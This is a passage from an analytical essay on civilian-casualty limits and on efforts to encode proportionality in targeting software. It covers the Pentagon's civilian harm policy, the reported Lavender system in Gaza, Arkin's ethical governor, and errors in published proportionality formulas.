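Whether this breaks the law is in dispute. The Inspector General wrote that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the policy that the law requires. According to an analysis in Just Security, the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, much the same at a House hearing. Driscoll said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested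 that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, maintains that the Pentagon complies because the centre still has full-time staff.

Colby's office expects to finish reviewing the policy by 31 December 2026. In April, Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. But ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States sent no delegation to a Brussels meeting of the international civilian-harm group it co-founded.

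Changes to who may approve a strike could matter more for thresholds. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel and reports that the administration lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. If they are right, junior commanders now decide some strikes that senior ones once decided, though outsiders cannot tell which.

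A designer would also have trouble finding an official figure for how certain a positive identification must be. The Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not tied positive identification to defined levels of certainty. The Joint Staff replied that the action plan had never required it to do so.

### The allowances reported in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the Israeli army used it with little human oversight and a permissive policy on casualties. According to +972 Magazine, his evidence was testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI used to generate targets.

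In the officers' account, Lavender marked targets, but people decided how many civilians the army would accept killing along with them. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its height, including low-ranking members of armed groups, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers said that in those weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

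In December 2024 the New York Times reported similar figures, drawing on military records as well as interviews. It described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike. This strengthens the officers' account of the 20-civilian allowance, but the records are not evidence for what they said about Lavender.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military replied that Lavender's output was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. It told the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October but that its forces followed the law.

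The military's reply and the officers' testimony can both be true, because a person formally decided, even if the review was brief. In a passage Longreads (2024) published, one officer said that he and his colleagues often served as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that rate, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

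Lavender's reported error rate was about 10%. If that is a share of the people it marked, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 mistakes. Such mistakes also undermine the allowance for civilian deaths, which assumes that each strike has a military target. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes, each aimed at one marked man and expected to kill 15 bystanders. If ten of the men are civilians, those ten strikes would kill about 150 bystanders and the ten men for no military gain, and a limit of 20 expected civilian deaths per strike would permit all ten.

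The place of attack also matters. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system, called "Where's Daddy?", helped the army strike marked men at home at night with their families. An allowance of 15 civilian deaths would permit a strike expected to kill a household of eight civilians. A limit of zero would have forced officers to look for another time or place, or to give up the strike.

### The case for a number, and against it

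The main argument for a casualty limit is that it makes people discuss civilian deaths before a campaign starts. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without an NCV or something like it "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation". Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought this mattered most in air campaigns, where the people ordering strikes may never meet the population they are bombing.

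Numbers also make decisions easier to compare and audit. In March 2015 an American strike on a checkpoint near Hatra, Iraq, probably killed four civilians. According to BuzzFeed News, the military's inquiry compared the strike with a written standard, "NCV = 0", and found that the strike had not met it. If the standard had been only the word "excessive", the investigators would have had much more to argue about.

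Woods also said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but Defense Daily printed no figures to support it. Commanders may set low values in wars where they already have more time, better surveillance or fewer targets in cities, so a simple comparison between wars would exaggerate the effect of the value.

However, nobody can derive the limit from the law. Law professor Geoffrey Corn told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine has a table in which a tank is worth two civilian casualties. McDonell wrote that the limit for Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths damaged relations with its government, while the Iraqi government was asking for more aggressive support. A government is free to be stricter than the law for political reasons. But civilians in Mosul were as worthy of protection as those in Kandahar, and a program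 that inherited both limits would treat them as less worthy.

McDonell objects on moral grounds that a value above zero makes civilian deaths something a force plans for. Most of the officers he met were conscientious and tried to avoid killing civilians, but he still thought the number implied that Americans valued foreign lives less than their own. Someone who accepts the proportionality rule could answer that the law already allows some expected civilian deaths, and that leaving out the number only makes the choice harder to see. This answers the claim that the number creates the problem, but officers who see "10" every day may still stop noticing the difference between zero expected deaths and nine.

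Some officers thought that a limit of zero was too strict. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that it gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that if such a limit were announced, militants would always travel with a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. An enemy could exploit any known limit in this way, and an Army spokesman gave McDonell the same reason for keeping the number secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the force obeyed the limit.

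In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Scott Graham (2018) rejects the charge that the NCV was a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a guilty state of mind. His defence requires commanders to make sure that nobody applies the value "presumptively" or "conclusively", and to take constant care to spare civilians when they assess proportionality.

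These conditions seem right, and they exclude the program that fires at 10 or below, where the number is conclusive because no further judgement follows it. Graham's argument is also about criminal guilt, and a practice that is not a war crime can still be unlawful or bad policy.

### Two hundred strikes

A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total, because it does not limit the number of strikes. If a force makes 200 strikes and expects four civilian deaths in each, every strike is within a limit of 10, but together they are expected to kill 800 civilians. The proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time, so each strike might be lawful. But a government that would accept four deaths for one target might not accept 800 for the campaign, and a per-strike limit does not require anyone to decide whether the total is acceptable.

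McDonell did a similar calculation for the war against Islamic State. The coalition acknowledged 4,589 strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2016, and a limit of 10 civilian deaths for each strike would have allowed 45,890 deaths. He noted that the real toll was far lower, with Airwars counting at least 2,831. Even if all of those people had died in 2016, the average would be about 0.6 per strike. The limit was a poor guide to what the coalition did because commanders rejected or changed many strikes that it would have allowed. A program that approved every strike within the limit would not do this.

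A force could instead count deaths per day or over the whole campaign. The next table is for a force that plans ten strikes a day for 20 days, again with four expected deaths per strike.

| Limit | Strikes that go ahead | Expected deaths in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per strike | All 200 | 800 |
| 20 per day | Five a day, 100 in total | 400 |
| 300 per campaign | 75, until the limit runs out on day eight | 300 |

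A daily limit mostly delays civilian deaths. If the other 100 targets are still there on day 21, the force can attack them over the next 20 days, and the total still reaches 800. The delay helps because it gives people time to notice bad estimates. But any unused allowance expires at midnight, which tempts officers to use it up.

The New York Times reported that an Israeli order of 8 October 2023 let strikes in Gaza endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called the limit a precaution to cap the number of strikes, but the law professor Michael Schmitt warned that officers might read it as a quota. The army dropped the limit after two days. Over a 30-day month, it would still have permitted 15,000 expected deaths.

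Only a campaign limit restricts the total, but it works on a first-come, first-served basis. If strikes on minor targets use up the 300 in the first week, an absolute limit will bar a strike on day nine that would have saved a town. An approval limit seems better here. When the running total reaches 300, whoever authorised the campaign has to decide whether the results so far justify going on. Stopping has to be a real possibility, or the decision will resemble Gersten's midnight calls.

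The running total should include the deaths that investigators find as well as those that analysts expected. Suppose analysts expected 200 deaths from the first 50 strikes of a 200-strike campaign, and investigators find 350. If the same error continues, the whole campaign will kill about 1,400 people instead of the expected 800. Investigating deaths during the campaign would let the force learn this after a quarter of the strikes.

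A cumulative limit also closes a loophole in per-strike limits. Under a per-strike limit of 10, a single strike on a compound with 16 expected deaths is not allowed, but separate strikes on each half, with eight expected deaths each, are allowed, even though both options add 16 to the running total.

Software can easily keep such a total if every weapon reports to the same counter. A total is harder to enforce when weapons cannot communicate after launch. If a commander launches 50 drones that can each make one attack, and each has its own limit of 10, their strikes could total 500 expected deaths without any drone exceeding its limit. To keep the total within 300, the commander would have to set each drone's limit at six before launch.

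## Turning proportionality into a table or formula

Unlike a fixed limit on expected deaths, the proportionality rule takes into account what an attack would achieve. To apply the rule, a program would have to represent military advantage as well as civilian harm, and somebody would have to decide how much harm a given advantage can justify. A few researchers have expressed such decisions as tables and formulas. Many of the numbers in them are placeholders or missing, but a reader can at least apply them to a case and see the result.

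### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin built a prototype of his ethical governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. When a robot's control program proposes to use lethal force, the governor works through these steps before the hardware can act:

1. **Identification.** If the sensors' certainty about the target is below a threshold set before the mission, the governor blocks the attack.
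2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares facts such as "target is near a hospital" with a list of bans. A single match blocks the attack.
3. **Obligation.** At least one order must require the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, the robot holds fire even if nothing forbids the attack.
4. **Search.** Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards those that would break a ban, and keeps the position with the least damage and fewest casualties.
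5. **Table.** The governor looks up how much harm the target's importance allows. If the best position exceeds that, it repeats step 4 with a less effective weapon. When it runs out of weapons, it blocks the attack.

The bans come before any weighing, as they do in the legal tests, so no target can be valuable enough to justify an attack on a hospital. The bans that come from the law of war are in a permanent store, which takes two people's permission to change. Orders for a particular mission are stored separately.

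Step 4 only partly meets the duty to minimise harm, which also covers the choice of weapon. In the published algorithm, the search stops at the first weapon whose harm the table allows, without checking whether a smaller weapon would do less harm. The search also leaves out waiting. If the grey pickup were on the shopping street and the governor had an order to attack mortar crews, the governor would look for the least harmful way to hit the pickup there. It would consider the open road three minutes away only if every option on the street failed and the robot had to plan again.

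### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype on a simulated drone that could attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two zones. The drone's controller selected every enemy it identified for attack, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The list of bans covers identified targets near a cultural landmark, and the software treats the cemetery as a landmark. The governor blocks the attack at step 2 and reports which ban applied, without weighing the soldiers' importance against any harm. The scenario shows that the software can apply a ban, but people had already made the difficult judgements about whether a cemetery counts as a landmark and how near is too near.

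In the other scenario, the governor does weigh civilian harm against the value of the target. An enemy convoy is between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no ban, and an order requires it. The governor tries different release positions for a bomb. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, which is banned, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for this target. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi, and allows the attack.

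A careful human planner might well choose the same position, but the demonstration doesn't help much in judging whether the attack is proportionate. The team rated the military necessity of targets in the area 2 out of 5, which they called relatively low, but described it as moderate when discussing the convoy. They did not explain why destroying a small convoy would justify killing a taxi driver. The drone also carried missiles that endangered a much smaller area. In the simulation's invented data, a missile had a 20% chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. A missile might have spared the taxi, but the published algorithm would stop its search at the bomb.

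Both scenarios also assume that the drone has correctly identified the soldiers, the convoy and the taxi. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, but believed it would eventually be possible despite the confusion of battle.

### Five levels of necessity, four of harm

This is the table that the governor consults at step 5.

| Military necessity | No harm | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
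|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The team described the values as purely hypothetical, so objecting to any particular cell would be unfair, but the format causes problems whatever the cells contain.

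Nobody defined "low", "medium" and "high". Suppose a strike on a level 2 target would kill six civilians. A headquarters that defines low harm as up to two deaths would have to reject the strike, while one that defines it as up to ten could approve it, and both could claim to follow the same table. The only hint in the demonstration is that the possible deaths in the taxi counted as low.

The bottom row is worse, because "high" has no upper limit. For a level 5 target, the table allows 50 deaths or 5,000, which in effect removes the proportionality test. Under the law, harm to civilians can be excessive whatever the target. A commander who badly wants a strike could also get the table to allow it just by raising the target to level 5.

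Zając (2023), a philosopher, thinks that autonomous weapons can often comply with the proportionality rule, but he rejects using a table to apply it. He discusses a similar grid in which harm and advantage are each rated marginal, moderate or substantial, and objects that people would argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of the meaning of "excessive". He says that Arkin's larger grid has the same problem. A table could still help a staff make consistent judgments, provided that somebody defines its terms with numbers.

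### An inequality with a missing number

Kwik and colleagues use numbers from the start. In their position paper, MA is the military advantage expected from an option and IH is the incidental harm. An option is a combination of target, weapon and method of attack, and it is legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

The threshold p marks where harm becomes excessive. Kwik and colleagues give it no value.

Suppose the mortar crew in the pickup counts as 10 units of advantage and the two bystanders as 2 units of harm. The ratio is 0.2, so the strike is legal if p is 0.5 and illegal if p is 0.1. The law does not set a value for p. The result also depends on how advantage is scored. If a different officer scores the same crew as 100, the ratio falls to 0.02 and the strike is legal at both values of p.

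Multiplying both sides by MA gives IH ≤ p × MA. With p at 0.5 and each death counted as 1, the rule allows up to five civilian deaths for a mortar crew worth 10 and up to 50 for a headquarters worth 100. Anyone who sets p and scores the targets therefore also sets the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed for each target, whether or not they mean to.

Article 57(3) requires an attacker to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer a similar advantage. The paper's formula for this duty, put into words, is "if x and y offer a similar advantage and x causes less harm, select x; otherwise select y". The "otherwise" clause covers every case in which the advantages differ, which Article 57(3) does not decide. If x has an advantage of 10 and one expected death, and y has an advantage of 1 and five expected deaths, the formula selects y. Swapping the labels x and y makes it select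 the other target.

### The 2023 version

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) revised the formulas and removed the odd clause. A target now passes if no other target offers the same advantage with less harm. However, "the same" now means exactly equal, so a target with an advantage of 10.1 and eight expected deaths would pass even if another had an advantage of 10 and no expected deaths.

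The larger change was to replace incidental harm with a value called Civ, the well-being of civilians, which the article defines as inversely proportional to harm. The proportionality test in the publisher's text is

MA ≤ p × Civ

The simplest reading of "inversely proportional" is Civ = 1 / IH. The next table applies both formulas to two invented options. Option A produces a large gain and causes one death, while option B produces almost no gain and causes five. The values of p differ because p measures something different in each formula.

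| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage (MA) | 10 | 1 |
| Incidental harm (IH) | 1 | 5 |
| IH / MA | 0.1 | 5 |
| **2022 rule, p = 0.5** | **Passes** | **Fails** |
| Civ = 1 / IH | 1 | 0.2 |
| p × Civ, with p = 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| **2023 rule as printed, p = 6** | **Fails, since 10 is more than 6** | **Passes, since 1 is less than 1.2** |

The printed rule allows option B, which kills five people for almost no advantage, and forbids option A, which kills one person for a much larger advantage. Changing p would not fix this. With Civ as 1 / IH, the rule amounts to MA × IH ≤ p. That product is 10 for option A and 5 for option B, so any p that allows A also allows B. The rule gets stricter as harm rises, but it also gets stricter as the advantage rises, which is backwards. If p were 10, option A would just pass, but it would fail if the same single death brought ten times the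 advantage.

This is almost certainly a slip, because Zurek and colleagues describe the test correctly in words, with p as the ratio that separates excessive harm from acceptable harm. The article's list of software modules also refers to formulas 4 to 10, although the article prints only 1 to 7, so the formulas were probably renumbered late on. Simply reversing the inequality sign would not work either, because a larger number of deaths would then make an attack easier to approve. A correct version, with p as in the 2022 rule, is

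MA × Civ ≥ 1 / p

With p at 0.5, the right-hand side is 2. Option A scores 10 and passes, while option B scores 0.2 and fails.

In the complete model, the error would not cause an attack in this example. An option must pass every test, and the minimisation test accepts only the option with the highest MA × Civ. That option is A, which has already failed on proportionality, so the system would hold fire. But the article presents the modules as separable and mentions a commander who uses only a "proportionality adviser", which would recommend option B. A reviewer would therefore have to test each module separately and work a few cases by hand, because the arithmetic makes obvious an error that is hard to see in the notation.

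### Thirty deaths or two

Both versions of the model turn the duty to minimise incidental harm into a search for the option with the most military advantage relative to incidental harm. The 2022 formula selects the option with the lowest IH / MA. The 2023 formula selects the one with the highest MA × Civ, which has the same effect.

Suppose one option would kill 30 civilians for 200 units of advantage, and another would kill two for 10 units. The ratios of deaths to advantage are 0.15 and 0.2, so the minimisation test selects the first option, even though the rule is meant to minimise harm. If the commander needed only 10 units, that choice would kill 28 more civilians than necessary.

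There is a reason for including advantage in the formula. A rule that minimised deaths and nothing else would always choose the most harmless option, even if it achieved nothing. Kwik and colleagues point out that commanders may reject a safer method if it costs too much military advantage. But the ratio does not solve that problem either. If a strike on the open road would kill nobody, its ratio is zero. The ratio stays at zero even if there is a 99% chance that the pickup will vanish into a garage first, because zero divided by a small number is still zero. The formula would therefore always wait for the road, although the law lets a commander take the risk of losing the target into account. (The 2023 version cannot score the strike on the road at all, because Civ would be 1 divided by 0.)

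It seems better to set the minimum advantage first and then choose the least harmful option that reaches it. If the commander needs at least 8 units, both options qualify and the rule selects the one with two deaths. If the commander needs 100, only the option with 30 deaths qualifies, and it may go ahead only if it passes the proportionality test. The same method applies to the pickup. If the crew is worth 10 and the minimum is 5, waiting is acceptable as long as the chance of losing the crew is no more than half.

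The 2023 model already has minimum values of this kind, which it calls the commander's goals, but it applies them alongside the minimisation test rather than before it. Running the tests in parallel causes another fault. If the option with the best ratio uses a banned weapon, the treaty test removes that option and the minimisation test removes all the others. The system then reports that no lawful attack exists, which at least means it holds fire, but the second-best option might have been lawful.

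### Where the numbers would come from

Zurek and colleagues call scoring each option the key technical and moral challenge, and probably the most controversial part of their approach. All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is much less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside.

They suggest two sources for the scores. Experts could write a formula that calculates advantage and harm from the weapon, the number of soldiers and civilians, and the buildings nearby. Or annotators could score many imagined outcomes, and a program could learn to predict their scores. The program would also learn the annotators' disagreements. If half of them scored destroying a bridge at 2 and the other half at 20, a standard model might predict about 11, a score none of them gave.

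Two of the same researchers had worked with Taylor Woodcock and Magdalena Pacholska on *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a working paper that sets out a way to weigh expected harm against expected advantage in decision-support software. The method calculates the score for military advantage from more specific scores, such as those for ground gained and disruption to the enemy. This makes the score easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide how many points a kilometre of ground is worth. Woodcock later concluded that decision-support systems currently cannot make the contextual judgements that proportionality requires, according to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023).

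### No common unit

The missing p reflects an older problem, which is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Harm is measured in deaths, injuries and ruined homes, and advantage in ground and destroyed equipment.

Even civilian harm alone is hard to add up. Zając asks whether maiming five people, or making twenty families homeless, is better than killing one person. He writes that we would take it as a sign of insanity if somebody claimed that one life was worth exactly seven homeless families but not eight. A program that scores harm with fixed weights applies an exact ratio of this kind every time it runs.

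The legal scholar Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, proposes measuring both military advantage and civilian harm in lives. The value of destroying a tank would be the number of people on the attacker's side whom it would otherwise have killed or injured. An attack would be allowed if the gain exceeded the harm, a calculation like the one the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed for pleasure and pain. Officers, lawyers and ethicists would set the values calmly beforehand, and states could agree to give extra weight to harm. As evidence that governments can put numbers on lives, Winter notes that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.6 million in 2016.

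That figure helps a government decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. It doesn't show how many lives a tank would have taken, and Zając thinks that commanders can rarely estimate how many people an attack will save. When they can, the calculation is easier but still open to argument. He discusses an American captain who had two wounded men and was under fire from a building that he knew contained a mother and her child. After other methods failed, the captain fired missiles at the building and killed them both. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would accept roughly one enemy civilian's death for each soldier saved, so the captain's choice falls within his limit, though it would have exceeded it if two mothers and four children had been inside.

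Winter's sum is also a stricter test than the legal one. If an attack would save four soldiers and kill five civilians, the harm exceeds the gain, so the attack fails Winter's test. The law forbids only "excessive" harm, and on Zając's reading close cases like this one are not violations. A state could adopt the stricter test as policy, but it should not describe the result as a calculation of what the law requires.

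The sum can also become too permissive, depending on how the attack is defined. Britain and several other states measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. Suppose an operation of 20 strikes is expected to save 100 lives, and each strike is expected to kill ten civilians. A program that compares each strike's ten deaths with the 100 lives saved by the whole operation would approve all 20, although together they are expected to kill 200 civilians. Winter accepts the broad view of advantage but insists that harm be counted just as broadly, including long-term damage to health. That would prevent this error, but he says states have been very reluctant to do it.

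### The reasonable commander

Courts ask whether the attacker's judgement was reasonable, so they do not need an exact ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. It held that an attack was disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, drawing sensibly on what was known at the time, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable commander standard.

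The standard leaves room for disagreement. Zurek and colleagues imagine an enemy's high command meeting in the hotel or the museum. Equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack, and either decision could be lawful.

Opponents of coding the rule can argue that a program cannot judge what is reasonable in the circumstances, since it applies values that somebody chose before the situation existed. But the standard also helps supporters, because if the law accepts a range of answers, a program can use any value of p in that range. If reasonable commanders would accept between one and six civilian deaths to stop the mortar crew, a program that allowed only one would stay within all of their limits.

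This argument works best at the strict end of the range. Haque, who takes a similar view of doubtful identifications, holds that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. That rule would be easier to code than the legal test because the designer would only have to find numbers that hardly anyone would call excessive. At the permissive end, six civilian deaths might be lawful if a commander had considered the particular crew and street, but hard to defend if a program allowed six every time.

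A range that is reasonable for one situation may also be wrong an hour later. If the base's soldiers have already withdrawn, the mortar crew threatens nobody there, and even one civilian death may be too many. A commander on the scene should notice the change, but a program would need a rule to account for it.

### Splitting the test between software and people

Zając agrees that no existing or foreseeable weapon can judge proportionality. He thinks a weapon does not need to, because the parts of the test can be handled separately. Software can estimate the harm, while people judge the military advantage and decide how much harm would be excessive. People can sometimes make these judgments hours or days before the attack.

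He describes several ways to use this. The most cautious is to send autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, which he thinks would cover almost all air combat, most naval combat and some deserts, jungles and fortified areas. For a planned strike, a commander could set a limit on acceptable harm in advance, and the weapon would attack only if its own estimate stayed within that limit. The commander's judgement would need an expiry date, because a building that is central to the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour, though a railway link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today.

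His most disputed proposal is a "price tag" for a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a target such as a tank in one sector of the front. This number would depend on the kind of target, unlike a single casualty limit for all strikes. It would reflect only the general benefit of the enemy having one tank fewer. It would not account for a particular tank blocking a vital road, so the weapon would be more cautious in that case than a soldier who knew about the road.

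The legal scholar Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that some delay must be acceptable, because otherwise armies could not use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to arrive. That is true, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a price tag may be days old. He argues more convincingly that the price tag covers only the part of the advantage that changes slowly.

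Daniele Amoroso, another critic, thinks assigning each target a number of civilian lives would trivialise proportionality. He cites the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that it is impossible to say that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając accepts that nobody can defend a figure like 241. But he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. If nobody could make even these judgements, human commanders could not apply the rule either.

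This seems right, but it leaves everything between one and 100 civilian deaths unsettled, and the limit for a tank has to be a single number. The argument supports a limit of one or perhaps two deaths much better than a limit of 20. Even a low limit assumes that the tank works, and Zając admits that a weapon may fail to recognise abandoned vehicles. If two in every ten tanks are abandoned and each strike kills two civilians, ten strikes kill 20 people for eight working tanks, or 2.5 deaths for each working tank instead of two.

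Estimating harm, the part of the test he gives to software, is also less straightforward than he suggests. He calls this "physics, not ethics" and notes that militaries already use software for it. But the estimates depend on population tables and building labels as well as physics, and those can be as wrong as the database entry for the school in Minab. A carefully chosen limit on civilian harm gives little protection if the weapon compares it with a wrong estimate. He also wants the estimates to include later deaths from lost water or power, which the American worksheet largely leaves out.

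Like any casualty limit, a "price tag" could lead a weapon to accept any strike within the limit, unless a separate rule makes it prefer a strike that kills no civilians, or wait for one. Zając expects machines to be good at such precautions, partly because an army can risk losing a machine while it waits for a clearer shot, though that depends on commanders being willing to lose them.

### More recent work

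Arkin has since moved from controlling weapons to scoring them in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper with Wagner and other colleagues that dates from May 2024 or later. It describes a scoring scheme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A score of 0 means the proposed use of a weapon is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian casualties as far as possible.

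The convoy, hospital and taxi scenario is used again as a test case, this time with many simulated variations. This improves on a single run because a tester could see whether the weapon's choice changes when the taxi moves a few metres. But the paper reports no results and leaves the legal minimum to the lawyer, so it doesn't supply the missing exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. The scheme would also need a scale on which one attack can be 20% more lawful than another. The paper summarises proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, whereas Additional Protocol I compares civilian harm with military advantage. A scheme that graded attacks on avoiding unnecessary force could give a high mark to one that used the smallest bomb able to achieve the objective but killed far too many civilians for the military advantage.

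Other researchers have simulated how judgements about proportionality spread through a group, using grids of cells that influence their neighbours. Such models may help to explain how a staff drifts towards accepting more harm, but they do not determine how much harm a particular target justifies.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military law and doctrine, includes a question about a target whose destruction would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualty makes an attack illegal and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can therefore pick the correct answer by matching it to the rule, without assessing whether 15 casualties would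 be excessive. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that the model could weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

Recent critics worry more about how the formulas affect the people who use them than about whether the formulas are correct. In a policy note, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS (2025)) warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and push aside legal and ethical reasoning. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the use of such numbers back to the Vietnam War and argues that relying on them too much could make civilian harm seem normal. Winter would answer that a group choosing values without time pressure may judge better than a frightened officer. Both views could be right, since the group may discuss the values carefully while the officer sees only the result, as a word on a screen.

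The wording on the display could make it easier or harder for an officer to question the result. The formula of Kwik and colleagues labels each option "legal" or "illegal", but a ratio and an unexplained p cannot establish legality. If the screen instead showed "two deaths expected, limit of five for a mortar crew, set on Monday by the brigade commander", the officer would know who set the limit and when, and could ask whether it still applied to a pickup on a shopping street.

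## Where expected-value rules fail, and what could replace them

The "two deaths expected" on the officer's screen is an expected value, an average that analysts calculate by multiplying the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The same figure could describe a strike that is certain to kill two people or one that has a 10% chance of killing 20 and otherwise kills nobody. The formulas of Zurek and colleagues compare expected values, so they have the same flaws as averaging.

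### What averaging gets right

Suppose a force can attack a certain kind of target in two ways. The first always kills two bystanders. The second has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing ten people, so it kills one on average. Over 100 attacks, the first kills 200 people and the second probably kills about 100. If the probabilities are right, no other rule for choosing between the two leads to fewer deaths on average than picking the one with the lower average.

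Averaging also keeps decisions consistent. If a staff refuses to destroy a rocket launcher on Monday when the strike would cause one expected death, then destroys an identical one on Tuesday when the strike would cause four, it could have achieved the same result with three fewer expected deaths by striking on Monday instead. A fixed exchange rate between gains and deaths prevents this. Averaging also makes use of all the evidence. If a new report raises the chance that a house is occupied from 10% to 20%, the expected harm doubles, but a rule based only on whether the house is "probably empty" gives the same answer.

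The law is roughly consistent with this. Gillard writes that the less likely a harm is, the less weight it gets in the proportionality assessment. She cites prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who argued in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina that a target's value also depends on the likelihood of destroying it. One attack in that case involved twelve shells fired from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment where a Serb leader was thought to be. The trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive. A majority on appeal faulted them for not concretely assessing the military advantage and for making no findings on the damage. Risks are hard to weigh without estimates, which is a decent argument for quantifying them.

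### Three certain deaths, or a small chance of 300

One strike will kill three people in a workshop beside the target. Another has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of starting a fire that spreads to a fuel depot and kills 300. Both average three deaths, so an expected-value rule treats them as equally bad. A hundred workshop strikes would kill 300 people. The next table shows the possible death tolls from a hundred depot strikes if the fires are independent.

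| Depot fires in 100 strikes | Chance | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
| One | 37% | 300 |
| Two | 18% | 600 |
| Three or more | 8% | 900 or more |

Many people would still rather avoid the depot. A defender of averaging can answer that each victim matters as much in a crowd as alone. If a commander accepts four certain deaths to avoid a 1% chance of 300, then over 100 such choices 400 people die, compared with 300 on average if the commander takes the risk each time. It is difficult to justify the extra hundred deaths on the grounds that the deaths were spread out.

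That reply seems right, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that 300 deaths do exactly 100 times the damage of three. A fire that kills most of a town's doctors will cause further deaths, which an analyst could add to the total but may forget. The second is that the bad outcomes are independent. If 100 drones share a software fault that has a 1% chance of showing up, either all of them start a fire or none does. The average is still 300 deaths, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 30,000, so repeating the strike no longer makes the total likely to be near the average.

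Some common measures of accuracy leave out such outcomes. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, explains that militaries rate bombs by "circular error probable", the radius of a circle that half of them fall inside. American bombers achieved about 1,200 feet in the Second World War and, even with unguided bombs, 30 feet by 1991, though the later figure comes from peacetime training. The other half of the bombs land outside the circle, and the rating doesn't show how far outside.

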